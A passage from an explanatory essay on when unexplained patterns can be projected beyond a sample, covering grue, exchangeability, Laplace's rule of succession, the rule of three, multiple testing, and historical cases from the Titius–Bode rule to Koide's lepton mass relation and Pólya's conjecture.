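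The calculation would be worthless if someone had found this diviner by searching through a million, because about one of them would have a perfect record by luck. Searches of very large data sets often have the same problem, and Cabrera's requirement is most useful there because it lets researchers discard most candidate patterns before they look.

Cabrera treats the match between bread prices and the sea level in Venice as a fluke that we should not use for prediction. But if we have good reason to think both will keep rising, we can predict that the sea will be higher when bread is much more expensive than it is today, even if the two are unconnected. The match itself does not give us a reason to expect either trend to continue.

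### Green and grue

Anyone who relies on frequencies alone also has to decide which frequencies to count. Goodman's word "grue", which covers green things examined before a certain date and blue things not examined before then, shows how hard this is. Suppose the date is 1 January 2050, and jewellers have examined 10,000 emeralds before then and found them all green. The frequencies of green and grue in the sample are both 100 per cent. We should expect an emerald first examined on 2 January to be green if we go by the frequency of green, but blue if we go by the frequency of grue.

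The past success of predicting green is no reason to prefer it to predicting grue. Someone who had always predicted grue would have expected the same colour as we did every time, and would have been right just as often. Nor is it a reason to reject "grue" that its definition mentions a date. Goodman defined a companion word, "bleen", by swapping the two colours. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green": a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is bleen and nobody examines it before then.

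The puzzle is much weaker in Joe's case. If a population contained many blue emeralds, a large random sample would almost certainly include some. But a random sample taken in 2049 cannot include stones first examined in 2050.

A strange-looking hypothesis is sometimes the true one. Until someone tried a tall enough suction pump, every trial fitted both the hypothesis that pumps raise water to any height and the hypothesis that they work up to about 33 feet and fail above that. The second hypothesis is the true one, though it resembles "grue" with a height in place of the date.

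Goodman's own solution, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), was that we should project "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it, and other words for the same things, in far more past predictions than "grue". This gives the right answer for emeralds, and it is a fair description of what people do. But it doesn't explain why our habits of speech should be a guide to the colour of stones. Going by habit would also have favoured the wrong hypothesis about pumps.

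On White's approach, we should ask what could explain each pattern. Something in the make-up of emeralds makes them green, and it would make unexamined ones green too. All emeralds could be grue without any stone changing colour, but only if people found just the green ones before 2050 and left all the blue ones for later. Nothing we know about emeralds or mining would explain that. The approach also works for pumps, since anyone who knew that air pressure was pushing the water up would have expected a limit to how high it could rise. The approach's weakness is that people relied on the colour of emeralds long before they knew any chemistry, when they could have had only a very vague idea of what explained it.

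### Norton's local facts

Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good projections from bad ones. The philosopher W. V. Quine had suggested that we may project "green" and not "grue" because only "green" stands for a natural kind, roughly a class of things that really belong together. Norton objects that nobody has a universal account of natural kinds. Scientists identify the kinds from the central terms of their current theories, so the rule depends on particular facts. John Stuart Mill's principle that nature is uniform has a similar problem, because the world is uniform in only a few respects. The principle is too vague to use unless it lists those respects, and listing them makes it no longer universal.

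Norton's alternative, under the slogan "All induction is local", is that every good projection rests on facts about its own subject matter. Projecting the melting point of bismuth from a few samples to the rest relies on the fact that samples of any one element are generally alike in their physical properties. Chemists know no such fact about wax, whose samples differ in ways that affect how they melt.

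Chemists can also use the background fact to see where to be careful. Norton says "generally" because some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points. A chemist who knows this can check whether bismuth also has several forms, which would reduce the risk of error more than melting another hundred samples of one form. Local facts can even support a projection about wax. If a factory pours a batch of candles from one well-mixed vat, the melting point of one candle is a good guide to the rest of the batch, though not to beeswax.

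For Norton, such facts justify a projection whether or not the person making it knows them. This explains how medieval cooks could be right to trust salt for reasons they could not have given. But it does not help someone who has to decide without knowing the facts. A person who had never heard of elements and had melted a few lumps of bismuth and wax would be justified in generalising about the bismuth but not the wax, and could not tell which generalisation was justified.

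### Are these facts explanations under another name?

A defender of Bhogal could say that Norton tacitly relies on explanation. We expect samples of an element to be alike because we think something they share determines how they behave. Chemists now know that the samples contain the same kind of atoms. Someone who knew nothing about atoms could still have believed that the samples had something important in common, and Bhogal's principle requires little more than that.

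But the belief could also have come from experience alone. If samples of iron agree with one another, and so do samples of lead and of tin, then samples of bismuth probably will too. Here one unexplained regularity supports another, and the support is real because the wider regularity covers many elements and has had many chances to fail. This raises the question of what entitles us to extend the wider regularity to a new element. Norton would look for further facts, and argues that a theory of induction without universal rules escapes Hume's problem. It isn't obvious that the search for further facts has to end, but the same is true of the search for deeper explanations.

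A chemist who is convinced that samples of bismuth have agreed so far by pure luck could not sensibly go on believing that samples of an element are generally alike, because that belief covers samples nobody has examined. Norton and Bhogal therefore give the same advice about bismuth, but they disagree about the electron. Physicists take all electrons to be alike, and on Norton's view this is enough to predict the next one's charge, with no need for the exception that Bhogal's principle would have to make.

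Local facts can also be a reason to expect a regularity to weaken. Suppose geneticists find that nearly all the carriers of a new variant at a clinic are anaemic, but don't know how the variant could cause anaemia. They know that diabetes was much less common among HNF1A carriers found outside the clinic, and that carriers of GCK variants showed no such drop. Even before anyone explains the new link, they have some reason to expect anaemia to be less common among carriers outside the clinic, though they can't yet say by how much.

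## What a sample alone can establish

Suppose the researchers know nothing about genes or blood. They have examined 20 carriers of the gene, and all 20 were anaemic. They can use probability theory to calculate how likely the next carrier is to be anaemic, but only with two assumptions. They must assume that the next carrier is the same kind of case as the first 20, and they must assume how likely each possible rate of anaemia is, leaving aside the 20 results.

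### Cases whose order makes no difference

Probability theorists call cases exchangeable if rearranging them would not change the probability of any series of results. For example, "anaemic, anaemic, healthy" must be as likely as "healthy, anaemic, anaemic". Exchangeable cases need not be independent. Someone who draws balls from an urn with unknown contents learns something from each draw, but has no reason to think one order of colours more likely than another.

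Projecting from a sample to a target requires the cases in both to be exchangeable, which means that the same results are equally likely in any order. Suppose the researchers examine 20 carriers in the city and plan to examine 20 on another continent. If they suspect that diet matters, they should think "20 anaemic, then 20 healthy" more likely than the same results in a thoroughly mixed order. The carriers are then not exchangeable, so the standard formulas don't apply.

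Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of cases as exchangeable must reason as if every case had the same unknown chance of success. After a long sample, they must also expect later cases to succeed at about the observed rate, unless they ruled out some chances at the start. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, considers this a profound solution to Hume's problem. Henderson describes exchangeability more cautiously, as a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. Henderson's description seems better, because the theorem gives a sceptic no reason to accept that past and future cases are exchangeable.

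Even when cases are exchangeable, past successes can make another success less likely. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, gives the example of Russian roulette played without spinning the cylinder again. If one bullet is equally likely to be in any of six chambers, the six pulls of the trigger are exchangeable, but each harmless pull makes the next more dangerous, and after five the sixth is certain to fire. De Finetti's theorem doesn't cover this case because the series has to end after six pulls.

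### Laplace's rule

In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect if every rate of success from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely at the start. After s successes in n trials, the next trial succeeds with probability (s+1)/(n+2). We can derive this from random points on a line:

1. Choose a point at random on the line and call it the marker. The share of the line to its left is the unknown chance of success, so every chance is equally likely.
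2. For each trial, choose another point at random. The trial is a success if this point falls to the left of the marker.
3. After n trials there are n+1 points on the line, including the marker, and they divide it into n+2 gaps. If s trials succeeded, s+1 of these gaps are to the left of the marker.
4. If we know only the order of the points, the next point is equally likely to fall in any of the gaps. The chance that it falls to the left of the marker is therefore (s+1)/(n+2).

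After 20 successes in 20 trials, the next trial succeeds with probability 21/22, or about 95 per cent, but the next 20 trials all succeed with probability only 21/41, or about 51 per cent. Twenty successes mean that the marker lies to the right of all the other points. The probability that the marker is the rightmost of 21 points is 1/21, and the probability that it is the rightmost of 41 is 1/41. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 21/41. The researchers can therefore be confident that the next carrier will be anaemic, but it is only slightly more likely than not that the next 20 all will be.

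Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. Zabell points out that Laplace, whom many people have ridiculed for this, immediately added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. His figure was for someone who knew only the number of past sunrises. On the same assumptions, the sun has only a 56 per cent chance of rising every day for the next 4,000 years.

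*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes another example from the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan. If 100 cases have all agreed, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all agreeing with them. De Morgan admitted that people don't think this way, and explained that such figures are minimums, which other knowledge may raise. But other knowledge can also lower them. If the researchers learn that they met all 20 carriers in an anaemia clinic, they should be much less confident about a carrier who has never been to one.

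### Assumptions made before the first case

Laplace's rule gives low probabilities to long runs of success because of its starting assumption. In a population of 1,000 carriers, anywhere from 0 to 1,000 could have anaemia, and the rule treats all 1,001 possibilities as equally likely. The hypothesis that every carrier is anaemic therefore starts with a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Zabell finds it unsurprising that a hypothesis we initially consider so improbable remains improbable until we have examined a large part of the population.

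The statistician Harold Jeffreys objected that this low confidence in general laws "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving the general law a substantial probability of its own. The simplest version starts with a 50 per cent probability that every case will succeed and spreads the remaining 50 per cent evenly over all possible success rates.

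It is also possible to start by treating every sequence of results as equally likely. The researchers then learn nothing at all, as if they were tossing a coin they knew to be fair. The same 20 anaemic carriers lead to very different predictions:

| Starting assumption | Next carrier is anaemic | Next 20 are all anaemic |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence is equally likely | 50% | about 1 in a million |
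| Every rate is equally likely (Laplace) | 95% | 51% |
| 50% chance that all carriers are anaemic (Haldane) | 99.8% | 98% |

The first two assumptions both seem neutral, since each follows from the principle of indifference, under which alternatives get equal probabilities when we have no reason to prefer one. With two carriers, the first assumption gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of 1/4. The second gives each of the three possible totals (none, one or both anaemic) a probability of 1/3, so the two sequences with one anaemic carrier get 1/6 each. If the first carrier turns out to be anaemic, the probability that the second is also anaemic is 1/2 under the first assumption and 2/3 under the second.

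Huemer argues that we should apply the principle of indifference to whichever alternatives come first in the order of explanation. In one of his examples, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, and makes sure a lamp is on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. The probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 if we treat "on" and "off" as equally likely, but 1/3 if we treat the three colours as equally likely. The second answer seems right because the marble's colour explains the state of the lamp. Huemer thinks the underlying chance of an outcome likewise explains which sequence of outcomes we get, so we should treat all the possible chances as equally likely, which leads to Laplace's rule.

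This argument works only if chances are more basic than the events they explain. Humeans deny this because they take chances, like laws, to be patterns in the events. Huemer concludes that Humeans ought to treat all sequences as equally likely and would never learn from experience, and he counts this against their view. A Humean could equally take this as a reason to reject Huemer's version of the principle.

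Huemer doesn't think Laplace's rule is quite right either, because it can never make a strict law probable. He considers giving a 25 per cent starting probability to a law that the outcome always occurs, and another 25 per cent to a law that it never does. A run of 97 successes would then make the first law 98 per cent probable. But after just one success we would be 83 per cent confident of the next, which Huemer finds hard to believe.

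Haldane's 50 per cent is no easier to justify. If the researchers had started with a 1 in 1,000 chance that all carriers are anaemic, their 20 cases would have raised it to only about 2 per cent. The probability that the next 20 would all be anaemic would then be about 52 per cent, almost the same as under Laplace's rule. People who start with different assumptions of these kinds will soon agree closely about the next carrier, but they can disagree for much longer about whether all the carriers in a city are anaemic.

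### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Surgeons often have to judge the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was written for surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. It recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley had explained in 1983. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n.

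If each operation carries a risk p, the chance of n operations without an accident is (1−p)ⁿ. To find the limit, we look for the risk at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 operations without a death, the limit is about 1 per cent, so the surgeon's technique could still kill 100 people in 10,000 operations.

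The approximation is less accurate for small samples, and Eypasch and colleagues recommend it only for more than 30 patients. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for trials with few patients. For the 20 anaemic carriers, the exact limit is about 14 per cent, compared with 15 per cent from the rule of three. Even if they are a random sample of the city's carriers, as many as about one in seven carriers in the city could be free of anaemia.

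The rule means that a clean record would be unlikely if the risk were above 3/n, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that the risk is below 3/n. To get a probability for the risk itself, we need a starting assumption about how likely each level of risk is. If we treat all risks as equally likely beforehand, as Laplace did, we get almost the same limit. Jeffreys's starting assumption, which is also common, gives more weight to risks near 0 and 100 per cent and lowers the limit to about 1.9/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that starting assumptions meant to be neutral can give conflicting results in such cases, and recommends using whatever real information is available.

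A cautious limit can also mislead people who treat it as an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators advise using the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that doctors report only after a drug is on sale. If none of 3,000 trial patients had a side effect, its listed frequency could be as high as 1 in 1,000, even if the true frequency is 1 in 100,000. A smaller trial would make the same side effect look more common.

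The limit applies only to cases exchangeable with the ones observed. A surgeon's clean record with healthy young patients does not limit the risk for frail old ones. The same problem arises in forecasting rare behaviour by AI models when real use differs from the tests.

### Searching for patterns

So far, the researchers have looked at only one gene. Suppose they instead compare 10,000 genes with anaemia, and that 100 of them really are connected with it. Their test detects 80 per cent of the real connections, and 1 per cent of the other genes pass by chance. They then test the genes that passed on a second, independent group of patients, using the same threshold:

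| Stage | Real connections | Chance matches | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After the first test | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| After the second test | 64 | 1 | 98% |

More than half of the 179 genes that pass the first test have nothing to do with anaemia. Each unconnected gene had only a 1 per cent probability of passing, but there were far more unconnected genes than connected ones. If the researchers had tested just one gene, and had good reason to give it a 50 per cent chance of being connected, the same result would have made them 99 per cent confident. Someone who sees only the successful result can't tell how confident to be without knowing how the researchers chose the gene. People who search through company data for predictors of stock returns have the same problem.

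Ioannidis used this kind of reasoning in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), which relates the chance that a finding is true to its probability before the study, the study's power to detect it and the threshold for success. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics thought some of his assumptions too pessimistic. Such assumptions greatly affect the result. If 1,000 of the 10,000 genes were connected with anaemia, 800 real connections and 90 chance matches would pass the first test, so about 90 per cent of the successes would be real.

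A second success is also much weaker evidence if many other attempts failed. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extends the calculation to several studies of the same question. Suppose there is one real relationship for every ten false ones, and ten teams each run a study that detects a real relationship 80 per cent of the time and accepts a false one 5 per cent of the time. If at least three teams succeed, the relationship has a 90 per cent chance of being real. If we know only that at least one team succeeded, the paper's formula gives about 20 per cent, because ten studies of a false relationship have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

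Moonesinghe and colleagues assume that the studies are independent and free of bias. Repetition can fail when they are not. Suppose the clinic gets most of its anaemic patients from one district and most of its healthy patients from another, and that fifty of the unconnected genes are more common in the first district. The test will detect this difference as easily as it detects a real connection. If the second group of patients comes from the same clinic, about 32 of these genes will pass both tests, along with 64 genes that have a real connection and one chance match. The second test will have removed nearly all the coincidences, but only about 66 per cent of the remaining genes will really be connected with anaemia.

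### Separating chance from scope

A simple formula can keep the risk of coincidence separate from the risk that an explanation doesn't reach the target. It is an illustration, not an established result. Let q be the probability that something explains the pattern as a pattern, r the probability that the explanation extends to the target if there is one, and b the chance that the pattern turns up in the target by luck if there isn't. Then:

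Probability that the pattern holds in the target = qr + (1−q)b

The formula counts the projection as a failure whenever the explanation does not extend to the target. The projection could still match the target by luck, but ignoring this causes little error if b is small.

Take a gene that the researchers found in their search, and leave out the complication about the two districts. After the first test, q is about 0.45, and after the second it is about 0.98. Let b be 0.01. Suppose that if there is an explanation, it has a 98 per cent chance of extending to the rest of the city, but only a 50 per cent chance of extending to another continent:

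| Tests passed in the city | q | Pattern holds in the rest of the city | Pattern holds on the other continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 44% | 23% |
| Two | 0.98 | 97% | 49% |
| Three | over 0.999 | 98% | 50% |

The second test is very useful for both predictions, but the third hardly changes either. The figure for the other continent will stay at about 50 per cent however many more tests the gene passes in the city, because those tests raise q but don't change r. They would raise q even if the explanation were a sample artefact, in which case r should be close to zero for anyone outside the clinic.

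In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, a reply to Huemer, Smithson quantifies a worry like Beebee's that laws might hold only until now. One hypothesis is that a process has a fixed chance of success for ever, and another is that its chance has been fixed until now but is about to fall to zero. No record of past successes can favour one over the other. If their starting probabilities are s and t, the chance that the next trial succeeds approaches s/(s+t) as the record grows, which is 50 per cent if s and t are equal. Smithson concludes that the principle of indifference supports scepticism about induction, if it supports anything.

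Few people would think it likely that a gene is about to stop working today, so they can set t close to zero and ignore it. The possibility that the gene's effect depends on something everyone in the city eats is harder to dismiss. Testing carriers of different ages and from different districts could raise r a little by ruling out other limits on the effect, but it could not rule out a dependence on that food.

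The researchers would learn far more by testing carriers on the other continent. Suppose the link has passed two tests in the city and so has a 49 per cent chance of holding overseas. If it then passes one equally good test there, that chance rises to about 99 per cent.

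## Historical cases from astronomy, physics and mathematics

In the anaemia example we could assume how likely a link was to extend to another continent. Scientists who have a real pattern but no explanation for it have to project it beyond their sample and wait to see whether it holds. The wait has ranged from a few years to more than a century.

### The distances of the planets

In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Titius noticed that a simple rule roughly gives the distances of the planets from the Sun. Johann Bode made it famous a few years later. If the earth's distance is 1, the rule is:

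distance = 0.4 + 0.15 × 2ⁱ

Venus has i = 1, Earth 2, Mars 3, Jupiter 5 and Saturn 6. No planet was known at 4. Mercury doesn't fit the sequence, so it gets only the constant term, 0.4.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.5 |
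| Uranus (found 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

The Titius–Bode rule is a numerical pattern found in the distances of the known planets from the Sun. Uranus was later discovered within about 2 per cent of the rule's next value after Saturn, and Ceres, the largest asteroid, was discovered almost exactly at the value between Mars and Jupiter where no planet was known. But the rule's value for Neptune is 29 per cent too large.

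The rule's two successes are less impressive than they look. Anyone who assumed equal ratios between the distances of Mars, a missing planet and Jupiter would also have put the missing planet at 2.8 astronomical units, because Mars's distance times 1.85 is 2.8, and 2.8 times 1.85 is Jupiter's distance, 5.2. Uranus was a better test. The ratios between the distances of neighbouring planets then known ranged from 1.4 to 3.4. If the ratio for the next planet had been equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the planet would have come within 2 per cent of the rule's prediction about one time in 20.

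Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, tested whether the rule needs a special explanation. They placed nine planets at random, discarded systems whose neighbouring planets were too close together to be stable, and fitted a general version of the rule to the rest. Without this stability requirement, our Solar System fitted much better than the average random one. With stricter requirements, the random systems fitted about as well as ours.

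The Titius–Bode rule worked as well as it did because a planet further from the Sun needs more room. Suppose each planet clears a zone that extends a third of its distance from the Sun to either side, and that these zones cannot overlap. If the planets are packed as tightly as possible, each is exactly twice as far out as the last, since (1 + ⅓)/(1 − ⅓) = 2. Looser packing gives only roughly regular spacing. This explanation also applies to Neptune, but it is vaguer than the rule and gives no reason to expect Neptune at 38.8 astronomical units rather than 30.1.

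People who wanted to save the rule could make exceptions. For example, they could leave out Neptune and put Pluto in its place, because Pluto's average distance from the Sun is 39.5 astronomical units. When Hayes and Tremaine also let every random system have one gap and leave out up to three planets, our Solar System fitted far better than the random ones. They attributed this to people having chosen the exceptions to suit our planets.

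Planets around other stars have reopened the question. *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation* (2020) compares real systems with 900 random ones and concludes that the planets' influence on one another, rather than chance, produced the spacing in the real systems that follow the rule. This is compatible with Hayes and Tremaine's result, and it gives more reason to expect regular spacing in a new system than to expect a planet at an exact distance.

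### The lines of hydrogen

Glowing hydrogen gives off light at certain sharp wavelengths, which physicists call lines. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, published a formula for the four he knew about:

wavelength = 364.56 × m² / (m² − 4) nanometres

Putting m = 3, 4, 5 and 6 into the formula gives 656.21, 486.08, 434.00 and 410.13. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured 656.21, 486.07, 434.01 and 410.12.

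For the next line, m is 7, so m²/(m² − 4) is 49/45. Multiplying 364.56 by this gives 396.97 nanometres. Balmer knew of no line there, and he considered that the formula might not hold beyond the first four. Then a colleague, Eduard Hagenbach, told him that astronomers had already measured this line and several more in the ultraviolet light of white stars. The formula fitted those too. The modern value for the fifth line is 397.01 nanometres, about 0.01 per cent from Balmer's.

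The formula also led physicists to lines of a different kind. In 1888 Johannes Rydberg rewrote it so that it gives one divided by the wavelength:

1/wavelength = R × (1/2² − 1/m²)

Here R is a constant. Replacing the 2 with a 1 gives a family of lines in the ultraviolet, and replacing it with a 3 gives a family in the infrared. By 1908 Theodore Lyman had found lines of the first family and Friedrich Paschen had found lines of the second, but nobody could yet explain why the formula worked.

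Niels Bohr explained Balmer's formula in 1913, 28 years after Balmer's paper. He proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, which are proportional to −1/m², where m is a whole number. When the electron drops to a lower level, the atom gives off the difference as light, whose energy is inversely proportional to its wavelength. Drops to the second level therefore produce Balmer's lines. Bohr also calculated the formula's constant, R, from the electron's charge and mass and Planck's constant, and came within about 6 per cent of the measured value.

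Bohr's theory also showed how far the formula extends. If R is adjusted for the charge of the nucleus, the formula works for any atom with a single electron, including helium that has lost one of its two, but not for ordinary helium. Astronomers had attributed some lines in starlight to hydrogen, and Bohr correctly reassigned them to helium with one electron, an error that astronomers could not have detected from the formula alone.

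### The masses of three particles

The electron has two heavier relatives, the muon and the tau, and nobody knows why the three have the masses they do. At the end of 1981 the Japanese physicist Yoshio Koide came across a relation between them:

mₑ + m_μ + m_τ = ⅔ × (√mₑ + √m_μ + √m_τ)²

Physicists already knew the masses of the electron (0.51100 MeV) and the muon (105.65838 MeV) precisely, so we can use the relation to calculate the third mass.

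1. The two masses add up to 106.16938. Their square roots are 0.71484 and 10.27903, which add up to 10.99387.
2. Let x be the square root of the tau's mass. The relation becomes 106.16938 + x² = ⅔ × (10.99387 + x)².
3. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives x² − 43.9755x + 76.778 = 0.
4. The solutions are x = 42.1541 and x = 1.8214. The second would make the tau lighter than the muon, so we keep the first. Squaring it gives a mass of 1,776.97 MeV.

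The prediction looked wrong at the time. It was more than two standard errors below the measured mass, which was then 1,784.2, with an uncertainty of 3.2 (Koide 2018, *What Physics Does The Charged Lepton Mass Relation Tell Us?*). According to Rivero and Gsponer (2008), in *The strange formula of Dr. Koide*, Koide soon added a correction term to make the formula match the measurement. About ten years later, better measurements lowered the mass to about 1,777, and the correction became unnecessary. Saad (2026), in *A Catalog of Lepton Mass Textures from Koide and Alikhanov Relations*, gives the current value as 1,776.93, with an uncertainty of 0.09. The original prediction is well within that range, and Koide could not have adjusted the formula to match this value because it had not yet been measured.

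There is still no accepted explanation. One difficulty is that the relation fits the masses physicists measure for free particles, while theories that might produce such a relation normally produce it for "running" masses, whose values depend on the energy at which physicists consider them. With running masses at one standard energy, the relation is off by about 0.2 per cent, far more than the uncertainty. In 2009 the physicist Yukinari Sumino suggested that new particles, which nobody has detected, might cancel the difference, and Koide favours a modified version of this idea.

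Mathematical structures that fit the data are quite easy to find. Saad combined Koide's relation with a newer one for neutrinos and found 400 distinct structures that agree with the data on how these particles mix. At most one of them can be the right explanation, so at least 399 fit the data without explaining it.

Rivero and Gsponer also describe a formula that the physicist Asim Barut published in 1979. It starts from the electron's mass and uses 137.036, a number physicists get from the strength of electromagnetism:

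tau mass = 0.511 × (1 + 1.5 × 137.036 × (1⁴ + 2⁴))

Barut's formula gives 1,786.2 MeV for the tau. In 1982 it fitted the measured mass better than Koide's formula did, with an error of 2 MeV against Koide's 7. Today Barut's is off by 9 MeV, about 100 times the measurement uncertainty. Neither formula had an accepted explanation, and anyone who had chosen between them by how well they fitted the tau would have picked the wrong one. There was already a reason to doubt Barut's formula, however, because it gives 105.55 MeV for the muon, which is about 0.1 per cent too low, and physicists knew the muon's mass far more precisely than that.

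### Patterns in whole numbers

A pattern in whole numbers can fail even though it involves no measurement error and a computer can check it in a vast number of cases.

In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya sorted whole numbers by whether they have an odd or even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so it goes in the odd group, and 10 = 2 × 5 has two, so it goes in the even group. The number 1 has none, so it also goes in the even group. Up to 10 the groups have five numbers each, but up to 20 the odd group has 12 and the even group has 8. Pólya conjectured that the even group is never larger when counting up to any number from 2 onwards. The numerical evidence consisted of calculations up to 1,500 (Humphries 2011, *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture*). The conjecture is false, and in 1980 Minoru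 Tanaka found that it first fails at 906,150,257.

The other famous case is Carl Friedrich Gauss's estimate of how many primes there are below x, a formula called the logarithmic integral, or li(x). There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). According to *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014), Gauss found that the estimate was too high everywhere up to 3 million and conjectured that it always is. *On the first sign change of θ(x)* (2014) reports that mathematicians had confirmed this up to 1.39 × 10¹⁷. But John Littlewood had proved in 1914 that the estimate becomes too low infinitely often. It first does so before 1.3971 × 10³¹⁶.

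### Why the patterns usually hold and rarely fail

Bernhard Riemann's work of 1859 explains why Gauss's estimate is usually too high. The logarithmic integral estimates the number of primes plus half the number of squares of primes, with smaller contributions from cubes and higher powers. There are 168 primes below 1,000, so there are 168 squares of primes below a million. Half of that is 84, which accounts for about two thirds of the gap of 129.

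Most of the remaining difference between the estimate and the count of primes comes from waves. Riemann studied a function, now called the zeta function, that equals zero at infinitely many points. Each zero adds a wave to the count, and the height of the zero determines how fast the wave oscillates as x grows. Usually the waves largely cancel, and the surplus from the squares keeps the estimate too high. Very occasionally, enough waves line up to outweigh that surplus, and the estimate becomes too low.

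Pólya's pattern has the same kind of explanation. Up to x, numbers with an odd number of prime factors have an underlying lead of about 0.68 × √x over those with an even number. This is about 3 for x = 20, where the actual lead is 4. The zeros of the zeta function add oscillations to this lead too, and around x = 906 million they cancel it.

Mathematicians had theoretical grounds for doubting Pólya's conjecture long before anyone found a counterexample, although the computed cases alone gave no reason to doubt it. As Humphries relates, Albert Ingham showed in 1942 that if the conjecture were true, the heights of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function would have to satisfy exact arithmetical relations. Mathematicians had no reason to expect such relations, so they were not greatly surprised when Colin Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958.

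The theory also shows why checking more cases helped so little with the primes. In Littlewood's proof, the waves can outgrow the surplus by a factor that increases like the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of x, which is about 1.3 at 10¹⁷ and only 1.9 at 10³¹⁶. Checking every number up to 10¹⁷ takes an enormous amount of work but covers very little of the range that matters. The rule of three, which would put the failure rate below 3 in 10¹⁷, doesn't apply because the numbers checked were the smallest ones and not a random sample.

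How strong the waves can get depends on the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. A zero off the line would add a wave that grew faster than the surplus and eventually swamped it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Any theorem that had assumed only the Riemann hypothesis is now unconditional, but not all the results about these patterns are of that kind:

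| Result | What it assumed | Status now |
|---|---|---|
| Pólya's conjecture is false | Nothing | Unchanged |
| li(x) is too low infinitely often | Nothing | Unchanged |
| It is too low somewhere below 1.3971 × 10³¹⁶ | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Stanley Skewes's first limit for this, 10^(10^(10^34)) | Riemann hypothesis | Unconditional, but long out of date |
| From 2,657 on, li(x) is off by less than √x × ln x / 8π (Schoenfeld, 1976) | Riemann hypothesis | Unconditional |
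| li(x) is too low for a share of about 0.00000026 of numbers | Riemann hypothesis and independence of the zeros | Still conditional |

Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak proved the last result, which is the most informative about how rare the failures are. *The centre of mass of the primes* (2026) puts their frequency at about one in 4 million, counting each tenfold range of numbers equally. This figure also assumes that the heights of the zeros have no exact arithmetical relations among them, the same kind of relation that Pólya's conjecture needed. The American Institute of Mathematics included this assumption among the unproved statements in a 2026 list of problems.

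People trusted the Riemann hypothesis after checking many cases. *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (2026) puts the number of zeros known to lie on the critical line before the proof at 12,363,153,437,138. Gauss's conjecture had passed about 10,000 times as many checks but was false. Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, remarks in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that mathematicians know it is correct but don't yet know what the proof is. They no longer have to extrapolate from the zeros they have checked, though nobody can yet give a readable account of why the pattern holds.

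### What separated the successes from the failures

The four formulas from astronomy and physics differ in how much their inventors could adjust:

| Formula | What its inventor could adjust | Fit at first | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titius–Bode | Three constants, two exceptions | Within about 5% | Two successes, then a 29% error |
| Balmer | One constant and a whole number | Within 1 part in 40,000 | Many more lines, including new families |
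| Barut | A factor and a power | 0.1% off for the tau | 0.5% off for the tau |
| Koide | A simple fraction | 0.4% off for the tau | Within 1 part in 40,000 for the tau |

Inventors also choose the form of a formula, and that choice is harder to count. Even so, it was clear from the start that Balmer's formula had been better tested than the planetary rule. Once Balmer had settled on the form, any one line fixed the constant, and the other three lines were tests that the formula passed very precisely. Titius used three constants and two exceptions to match six distances, so his rule had little chance of failing. Someone in 1885 who could not explain Balmer's formula still had good reason to expect a fifth hydrogen line near 397 nanometres.

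Koide's formula, which relates the masses of the electron, muon and tau, is harder to judge. It has almost nothing to adjust, but there are only three particles of this kind, so it has had just one mass to predict. It does much worse for quarks, and Rivero and Gsponer found it about 28 per cent off for the up, charm and top. The formula may well have an explanation that covers only the first three particles, but we would also expect a coincidence to fit one group and fail for related particles.

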